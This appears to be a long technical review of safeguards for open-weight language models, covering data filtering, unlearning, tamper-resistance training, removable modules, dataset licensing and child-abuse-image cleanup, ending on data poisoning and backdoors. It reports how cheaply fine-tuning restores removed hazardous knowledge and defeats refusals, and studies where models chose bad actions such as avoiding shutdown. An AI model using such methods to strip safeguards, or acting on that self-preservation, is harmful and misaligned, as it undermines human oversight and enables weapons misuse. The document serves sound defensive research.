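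Published accuracy figures can also make a classifier look better than it will be on a real corpus, where hazardous documents are rare. Researchers often report F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A classifier with 94% recall and 94% precision on a test set that is half hazardous and half harmless has an F1 of 0.94 and wrongly flags 6% of the harmless documents. With the same error rates on the 400-million-document corpus, it would remove 376,000 hazardous documents and about 24 million harmless ones, so its precision would be below 2%.

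### The dispute over precision

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, got a weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the data for a medium-sized model. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing already earns 25%, so they counted only the part above that:

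$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%.$$

The filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. At the chosen threshold, the model showed no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge or natural science. With more aggressive filtering, performance declined first in chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. The most accurate gave a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written rules on what counts as harmful. It reached an F1 of 0.96 but cost too much to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94, and the team used it for the actual filtering. They also tried combining the two in a two-step filter, but this did not help, and the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that their test documents,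 which a language model had written, were too unlike real pretraining documents. A developer that builds a filter should therefore check it on a hand-labelled sample of its own corpus.

Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. A member of its safeguards staff said that removing only material directly about such weapons had fairly small effects. Removing enough to have a substantial effect would probably have taken out so much chemistry and biology that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search tools.

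A researcher on the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment replied that this account left out details outsiders would need to judge it: how elaborate the filter was, how much related knowledge the models lost, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his team's experience, replacement matters a lot because extra general biology text makes up for most of what a filter removes by mistake.

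Anthropic's account includes few numbers, but it concerns much stronger models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model that gets half the questions right even when trained on unfiltered data has little ability to work out missing facts from the science it does know, while a frontier model may have a great deal. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for a public-interest developer, because its models are usually closer in size to the experimental ones and it cannot fall back on monitoring as Anthropic can. Filtering could therefore be the best available choice for Apertus even if it is a poor one for Claude.

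### Removing passages instead of documents

A filter could also be more precise if it worked on smaller pieces of text. A magazine article about greenhouses may contain one sentence on disease, and a document filter must keep or discard all of it. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

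Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They lacked the computing power to train models capable enough to test for dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security. They used its labels in two ways. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them, much as Apertus skips some words under Goldfish loss. In removal, a placeholder also replaces those tokens in the input.

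They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C$ predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount, $C'$. The slowdown is then

$$\frac{C}{C'}.$$

For the largest models in the study, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold and document filtering one of about 30-fold. Compute in this set-up grows roughly with the square of model size, so the token-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as good as one with 330 million. The smallest model trained had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure depends on extending the trend line to smaller models than the study tested, and is better read as "thousands" than as a precise number.

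Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

The pair separately tested how hard the filtering is to undo by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared the results with those for an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. At the largest model size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much text as undoing the unlearning, and undoing token removal took 13 times as much. Token removal was therefore about nine times as hard to undo as document filtering,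 even though their slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. A 7,000-fold slowdown thus does not mean that an attacker has to do 7,000 times as much work.

Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. When researchers randomly flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text and training a larger model, but general performance suffers. A small public laboratory may find document filtering easier to get right.

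### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Specialised biology models are a hard test of filtering because their developers already depend on it. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from sequences of words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically publish the weights. The developers of Evo 2, which works on whole genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

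Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how long such a gap lasts. They trained models of the widely used ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks on viral proteins but left them about as good on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Between the smallest model and the largest, filtered models gained only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting viral mutations, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins.

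The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins, which restored nearly all of the lost ability. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. That is less than half a percent of the pretraining compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The smallest models recovered almost at once.

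Restoring filtered knowledge takes more resources in larger models, so Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much bigger ones. The evidence is mixed. In their experiments, the fine-tuning data needed, as a share of pretraining data, grew with model size, but in Rathi and Radford's medical models that share shrank as the models got larger.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the filter in the 6.9-billion-parameter language models. They calculate that one full fine-tuning attack of the kind O'Brien and colleagues ran takes about 10 chip-hours, or $50, and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the filtered models still scored below the baseline after that attack, and nobody has measured the cost of a full recovery. But the cost of compute clearly isn't what protects these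 models, since the attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues say that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main problem is getting good data. WMDP's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Based on this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good set of documents for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, and that hazardous material may be harder to assemble than harmless proxies. EleutherAI therefore claims only "tamper-resistance", which it hopes is enough against people who lack data. It does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good material.

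The $200,000 figure is a weak guide to an attacker's costs. It includes the cost of the exam questions, which an attacker does not need. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so that data costs almost nothing. But useful documents about weapons are scattered, and a novice may not be able to tell which ones are accurate. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how much a model would still learn from a poor collection.

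Only one professional team has to gather the data, since everyone else can download its altered model. A developer can accidentally do that work for the team by publishing a list of the documents its filter removed.

For a filtered model of this size, $c_{\text{undo}}$ from the earlier requirement is therefore perhaps $100 of compute plus the cost of data and skill. This is enough to stop ordinary users and probably many skilled developers who know no biology, but not a professional team with a biologist or anyone who can download a comparable unfiltered model. One public laboratory's filter therefore reduces the overall danger mainly if other developers filter too.

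Maiwald and colleagues are more hopeful about controlling access to the data itself. Their medium-sized models remained poor at modeling viral families missing from their training data and did not readily generalize to them from other families. If databases restricted access to the sequences of the most dangerous viruses, an attacker would have much less data for fine-tuning. Restricting access works only for data that has not already been widely copied.

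### Information supplied at run time

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of proxy papers, each easy to answer with the abstract at hand and hard for a non-expert without it. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts. With the abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered baseline. They lacked the facts but could still understand biology, which also makes them useful to a student or a doctor.

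Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, wherever the information comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination of defenses withstood an attack in which the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

One reply is that a person who already has the right document needs little help from a model. This argument was more convincing when chatbots mostly answered questions. An agent can now find and compare documents itself and carry out a long series of steps, so much of its help comes from reasoning and persistence rather than remembered facts. A filtered agent still depends on what it can find, and it may miss a gap or an error that a more knowledgeable model would notice. This obstacle is modest and shrinks as search tools improve.

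The same property is useful when the developer hosts the model. EleutherAI suggests that a host could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. The university could do this for its own virologists and publish the filtered weights for everyone else.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering is much less effective against bad behaviour than against specific facts. Two other teams filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. In both cases, the models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to jailbreak than those trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues further tested one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune toward harmful behaviour.

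They suspect that the difference depends on how many documents teach each thing. A laboratory method is precise and appears in a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove nearly every source. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no particular fact, and a model can learn it from almost any human writing. A model may also need to have seen harmful text to recognise and refuse it. This explanation fits the results so far, but they offer it as speculation.

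Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about. They trained their medical models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model with document filtering declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They think the token-filtered model learned a simple rule, to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. If so, it could not easily learn to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while discussing another.

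The Apertus toxicity filter may make the model more pleasant by default, but there is little reason to expect it to make refusals harder to remove. Filtering is probably the wrong tool for the fraud requirement in the university's table, because writing a scam letter requires no rare knowledge, only fluency and a willingness to deceive.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

Some dangerous skills consist largely of useful ones. To find a flaw in a program, someone has to understand what the code does, guess where its author made a mistake and test the guess, which is also how programmers fix bugs. Filtering out articles about attacks leaves the model's understanding of code in place, and filtering out enough data to remove that understanding would ruin the model for programmers.

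The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to separate hacking ability from general programming ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. It launched the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found hacking material and vulnerability-research tasks in mid-training, a late stage that uses selected data, and in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed this material from both stages and kept general programming.

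*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which would slow an attacker down somewhat. But the previous model had scored only 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, and the new model is still far more capable of hacking than the previous one. Moonshot's stated aim was the narrower one of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, which a model can meet while still giving many people a skill they did not have.

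The small drop does not prove that filtering cannot work for hacking, because Moonshot also filtered late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the model appears to share its base with its predecessor, Kimi K3, and to differ mainly in later training. If he is right, the model had probably been trained on a lot of material about software security before the filtering began. Filtering late limits further practice more than it prevents the model from acquiring the knowledge. A developer could test whether the small drop is due to the timing or to filtering itself by leaving security material out from the start of pretraining while keeping the rest of the code. A public laboratory could afford to train a 7-billion-parameter model twice for this comparison, but a model of that size may be too weak at hacking for the filter to make a visible difference.

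## Training methods that try to make safety hard to remove

Data filtering does little to change a model's willingness to help with fraud, and it takes knowledge away from virologists as well as attackers. Developers can partly solve both problems during training. They can add examples of safe conduct to the training data, train the finished model to resist later changes, or confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that they leave out of the public copy.

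### Adding examples of good conduct

Most developers teach a model to refuse only after pretraining, when it has been trained on a great deal of harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) moved some of this teaching into pretraining. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones with added context. For example, it turned a page of lynching postcards into a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. The team converted the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those dialogues as articles on ethics.

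The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this material, then gave them all safety fine-tuning. After that, the models refused nearly every harmful request. The team then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
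| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worst, which fits the earlier finding that filtering out toxic text can make a model easier to jailbreak.

Maini and colleagues reduced the rate further, to about 8%, by using a warning tag. During pretraining, they inserted the tag throughout harmful passages, so the model learned to predict it near such text. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out this procedure, so the 20% rate from the data alone is a better guide to how safe the weights are on their own.

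These results matter most for a user who might weaken a model's warnings by accident, such as the hospital in the university's list of requirements. They provide much less evidence about someone who sets out to remove the refusals, because the main experiments tested only harmless fine-tuning.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how a model itself behaves rather than how it responds to harmful requests. The internet has many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate those systems. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. For one of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios that offered a choice between an acceptable action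 and a tempting but bad one, such as avoiding shutdown.

The team had written the synthetic documents to match some of these scenarios, so the fairest test is the 1,503 scenarios it held back. On these, the ordinary model chose the bad action 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained with the added documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus helped less, lowering the rate to 22%.

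Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for good conduct. The added documents clearly taught the other model which answer an AI should give. No one knows whether it would act that way as an agent, because models of this size are too weak to test on long, realistic tasks.

The effect of the added documents lasted through both the usual fine-tuning for chat and harmless fine-tuning. After the chat fine-tuning, the model trained with the documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, on scenarios that matched the documents and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general. Someone who wants a badly behaved copy of the model can therefore probably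 still make one.

A small laboratory could use this method on someone else's base model, because it also works late in training. Each full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, but the team also tried adding the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end. After chat fine-tuning, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout training.

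### Suppressing knowledge after pretraining

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers that later layers use. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), published in 2024, retrains some of the weights so that the numbers for hazardous text point in an arbitrary direction, while those for ordinary text stay nearly the same. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the numbers for harmful requests far from their original values. Both methods take little compute because they need no new pretraining.

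However, much of the knowledge seems to stay in the weights. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied RMU to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed, and the score rose back to 78.3%. This data is unlikely to have taught the model that much biology, so most of it must still have been in the weights.

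Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for this kind of retraining. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that has already been through unlearning or refusal training. It fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps as an attacker might, measures how much harmful ability has come back, and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack recovers less. At the same time, it trains the original to stay good at ordinary text. In simplified notation, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

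$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{harm}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{useful}}\,L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

Here $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over many such attacks. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the attacked copy still fails at the harmful task, and $L_{\text{useful}}$ is low when the unattacked model does well on ordinary text. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each goal counts.

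In the first tests, TAR made hazardous knowledge much harder to restore than RMU did. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The attacks were 500 steps long by default. The original model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. After the attacks, the version trained with RMU averaged 64.9% and the one trained with TAR averaged 35.2%.

TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version, 72.5% against the ordinary refusal-trained model and 84.8% against one with circuit breaking. The last figure comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but O'Brien and colleagues also found circuit breaking easy to undo when they used it without filtering.

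Later tests of safeguards added after pretraining were discouraging. Maiwald and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the ability that a safeguard removed, with negligible compute.

If the knowledge is still in the weights, fine-tuning only has to restore access to it, which takes far less data than teaching a subject from scratch. The developer must also release the model after training against only a sample of possible attacks, and an attacker can then try many settings and keep whichever works. Tamirisa and colleagues saw signs of this in their own tests, where TAR was less reliable against methods that train only a small set of weights and against some update sizes not used in its training.

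Training can also teach a model to pass a short test without making its defence much stronger. In one early version of TAR, the model strongly resisted the first few steps of each simulated attack, then quickly gave way. The team fixed this by changing how it measured $L_{\text{harm}}$, but a developer that tested only those first steps would have thought the early version worked. Unlearning and TAR may still stop people who make one quick attempt, but a public developer should not rely on them to stop a skilled attacker.

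### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a removable part

Deleting the weights that hold a piece of knowledge should last longer than suppressing it, but in an ordinary model those weights also hold much else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed training the model so that the knowledge is held in separate weights. At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the small change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on the text. If biology text can change only one region of the network, the developer can delete that region later.

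Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They reserved about 3% or less of each layer for it and treated the text in three ways:

- **Text labelled as biology** passed through the whole network but changed only the reserved weights.
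- **A sample of the other text** passed through with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- **All remaining text**, some of which contained biology that nobody had labelled, trained the whole network in the normal way.

After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

This approach works well despite labelling mistakes, which are a serious problem for filters. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change them more than other text does. Shilov and colleagues tested this effect by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove its Spanish. They left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million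 tokens of it. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens.

The deletion was also about as hard to undo as filtering. The team had to fine-tune the Wikipedia model on 92 million tokens of biology to bring its biology back to the level of an unfiltered model. A model trained with a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The result shows that the idea can work, but these models are tiny by current standards, so it doesn't show how well the idea would work in a model people would want to use.

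Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each layer for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for private code, the programming language Lisp. Each module learns mainly from text on its own subject, and the developer can switch it on or off after training. With four subjects, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

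The university could pretrain once, keep the virology module on its own server for its virologists, and publish the rest of the model. This is better than giving the virologists a filtered model and a database, because the full model has been trained on virology, while the filtered model could only look up passages. The university should host the full version instead of handing out copies, since anyone could add a leaked module back to the published model. In the 800-million-parameter models, each module had only 49 million parameters, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

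Roland and colleagues also tried a simpler way to get two versions. They pretrained on filtered data, froze the model, and trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) on the text they had left out. This worked about as well as the modules when the labels were accurate and only one restricted subject was switched on at a time. The adapters did worse when several were active at once. A university that needs only one restricted version could reasonably start with an adapter, although the researchers warn that their small amounts of specialist text may have favoured this method.

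Modules have a clearer advantage when labels are missing. The team measured how much of the ordinary model's training it would take to predict the restricted text as well as each model being tested, so lower is better. With half the text unlabelled, the figure was 60% for the model with its modules removed and 85% for both filtering and adapters. The 60% is high partly because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict a virology paper, such as grammar and common scientific phrases, from other text.

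Roland and colleagues tested only mild tampering. They used about half a million fine-tuning tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models, and did not test whether fine-tuning for chat would weaken the separation.

Jin and colleagues examined that second problem using finished models, so a developer would not have to repeat pretraining. Their method applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer, copied from the experts that received hazardous text unusually often. Further training moved hazardous knowledge into the new experts, while the original experts were trained on general text without the new ones. They then removed the new experts and applied a small amount of RMU to suppress the remaining hazardous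 knowledge.

With the new experts removed, Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. Restoring them raised it to 80.8%, so most of the knowledge the model lacked without them was stored in those experts.

The paper's main comparison makes the method look more durable than it would be in a downloaded model. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the new method scored 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for RMU alone. But the team fine-tuned the full model, where the removable experts could absorb much of the hazardous knowledge, and took those experts out afterwards. The public copy doesn't include those experts. When the team fine-tuned the stripped base model directly, the score reached 63.0%.

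Removing the experts without any RMU had left the score at 62.9%. Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought back whatever RMU had suppressed. The same thing happened with a second model, while a third kept more of the benefit. On Qwen3.5, the lasting part was

$$\frac{83.2 - 63.0}{83.2 - 25} \approx 35\%$$

of the knowledge above the level of guessing. That is a real gain over unlearning alone, but it is well short of what the 42.8% suggests, and nobody in this experiment was trying to restore the knowledge. The practical lesson for a developer is to finish its own fine-tuning before removing the experts.

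Encryption and hardware locks could help protect the version that stays private. Encryption protects the weights while they are stored or sent, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them. A chip that keeps the key and decrypts the weights internally could prevent this, unless someone breaks the chip's security. A hospital could then run the full model on approved machines without being able to extract it. Such a lock can't protect the public copy, because a model that runs only on approved machines and can't be altered by users is no longer open-weight.

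### Costs, and what to combine with filtering

Some of these methods reduce a model's useful abilities much more than others. The researchers measured this loss in different ways, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Cost in useful ability | Use alongside filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pages, refusals and ethics (Maini and colleagues) | Little or none on nine standard tests | Replaces the deletion of toxic text |
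| Documents about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | 2 to 4 points on average over seven tests | Works with or without a filter for text about AI |
| Circuit breaking (tested by Tamirisa and colleagues) | Conversation score of 8.0 instead of 8.1 out of 10 | Adds protection when the prompt supplies the missing facts |
| TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 10.6 points on general knowledge | No result for the combination |
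| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | About 6% slower learning of general knowledge | Alternative where labels are poor |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | Slight | Alternative where users need different versions |
| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | 1 to 6 points on MMLU | For models whose pretraining is already finished |

Filtering works best alongside methods that change behaviour, so it makes sense to add examples of good conduct to the training data. Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents worked about as well whether or not they also filtered out discussion of AI. A developer can therefore limit filtering to hazardous knowledge and leave in stories about rogue AI.

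Circuit breaking is worth adding to a filtered model because its drawbacks are small. Developers should apply it after removing hazardous knowledge, not instead of removing it. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 63.0% on the biology questions when the team had removed experts from the model before applying RMU, and 78.8% when they had applied the same RMU to the original model.

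TAR is harder to recommend because a loss of more than 10 points is a lot for a public model that already trails the commercial ones. The average also understates the loss from the removable experts. In the biology experiments, more than half of the MMLU loss came from biology and health questions, which would matter to a medical school.

A sensible plan for the university would be to filter out the weapons-related biology, add refusals and rewritten pages in the national language, and train a private adapter for its virologists. The refusals should make the model less likely to write a scam letter for an ordinary user, and may survive a hospital's fine-tuning. They will not stop a fraudster who can fine-tune the model, since he can easily write a few hundred training examples himself.

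## Making a training dataset secure and fit to publish

The university's plan works only if the university knows what is in its training data. A public-interest developer usually wants to publish that data too, so that others can check its work and train their own models. The dataset then has to meet four demands:

- The developer has a legal right to use each document and a record of where it came from.
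- The dataset contains nothing illegal, such as images of child sexual abuse.
- Nobody has planted material in it to change how a model behaves.
- The terms on which people can get each part match the danger of that part.

Meeting one demand does little to meet the others. An openly licensed scientific paper can contain hazardous knowledge, and an attacker can release a planted document into the public domain.

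### Lawful and recorded origin

Most language models learn from web pages whose owners never agreed to that use. If a company keeps its corpus private, owners have trouble finding out what it used, but anyone can search a published corpus. The Pile, a corpus that EleutherAI released in 2020, drew takedown notices under US copyright law.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested whether developers could do without such pages. They collected about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it meant to be in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, old books, open-source code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

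The team spent much of its effort checking that licences were genuine. To avoid "license laundering", in which someone reposts another person's work under an open licence they have no right to grant, it used only sources where it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence, and it rejected several ready-made collections. For YouTube, it picked more than 2,000 channels by hand. For web pages, it used software to search 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons notices. Such a notice may cover only a photograph on the page, so the team manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where the licence covered everything.

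A licence on a whole corpus does not replace this work, because it may not cover the individual documents. The open licences on several large web corpora, including Ai2's Dolma, cover only the collection, and the documents' authors keep their copyright.

Some mistakes will get through anyway. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't find every laundered licence (one applied by someone who doesn't hold the copyright), that owners may have changed their terms since late 2024, and that a public-domain government report may quote a book still in copyright. An open licence also doesn't show that the author had AI training in mind. Apertus removes the pages of sites that object to crawlers, and a developer could apply that rule as well as checking licences.

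The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby pages have open licences. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B did better on most tests, but it had trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of licensing.

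A smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison. The team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. FineWeb, a carefully filtered corpus of ordinary web text, gave the best results on most benchmarks, while the Common Pile gave the best results on the two that test academic and scientific knowledge. At this scale, openly licensed text is about as good as web text for some purposes and worse for others. The larger problem is quantity, since the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens.

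Finding enough text will be a much bigger problem for the university, because the Common Pile is mainly English. Common Corpus, a similar collection, covers more languages but lacks full licence records for some of its documents. The university could ask the national parliament, library and broadcaster for text, but it would probably still need some ordinary web pages to have enough for pretraining.

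Kandpal and colleagues also avoided text generated by language models trained on unlicensed data, because nobody has settled who may license it. This rule conflicts with the advice to add synthetic refusals and rewritten pages, which developers usually generate with such models. The university could label all synthetic text with the name of the model that generated it. If a court later restricts text from such models, the university can at least leave it out of the next version.

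### Illegal content

LAION-5B is an index of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford discovered that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. According to Fortune (2023), anti-abuse researchers had previously thought that some image generators produced such material by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children. The discovery meant that some models had probably learned from images of real abuse.

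LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the index, had filtered it for such material before release, but the filters missed these links. LAION withdrew the index at once and spent eight months cleaning it (LAION, 2024).

LAION cleaned the dataset using hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. Identical files always have the same hash. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for abuse images they have identified. LAION obtained about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, along with a shorter list from the Stanford researcher. It compared them with the hashes of its own images and removed 2,236 matching links. Nobody had to open a link or look at a picture, which matters because viewing such material can be a crime.

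LAION could do this quickly because it already had a hash for every image. It had computed the hashes in early 2023 for a different purpose, to let people detect replaced images. The index contains only links, so someone who gains control of a web address can replace the image there. Anyone who downloads the images can compare each one with its stored hash and reject those that have changed.

Hash lists include only images that somebody has already reported, and an ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops or resizes the picture. Stanford's researchers also used perceptual hashes, which match near-copies. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images, but that bound covers only images that its partners knew about in July 2024.

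To reduce the remaining risk, LAION also removed pairs that an image classifier had rated almost certainly unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. Nearly all the confirmed matches had received such a rating. This step removed about 65 million pairs, roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash, but only 1.1% of the dataset. A stricter version also leaves out most adult content. People who want either version must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

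Old copies of the index remain in circulation, and LAION cannot delete them. It asks their owners to compare them with the new version and remove any entries the new version lacks. Those entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few lead to abuse images. Removing entries doesn't change models already trained on the old index.

Human Rights Watch separately reported 399 links to pictures that might expose children's private information. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every match. A dataset of this size loses almost nothing when its maintainers remove links that have been reported but not confirmed.

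Outsiders could find the abuse images because LAION had published its index. They can't run the same check on a company's private image collection. But publication also let anyone download links to illegal pictures, and about a thousand of those links still worked more than a year after LAION compiled the index. A developer should therefore scan a dataset against expert hash lists before publishing it, even if someone else has already published the data. The Apertus team mostly left this scan to an earlier publisher.

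### Planted data

Data poisoning means adding material to a training set to change how the resulting model behaves. The change is often a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary safety tests will probably miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

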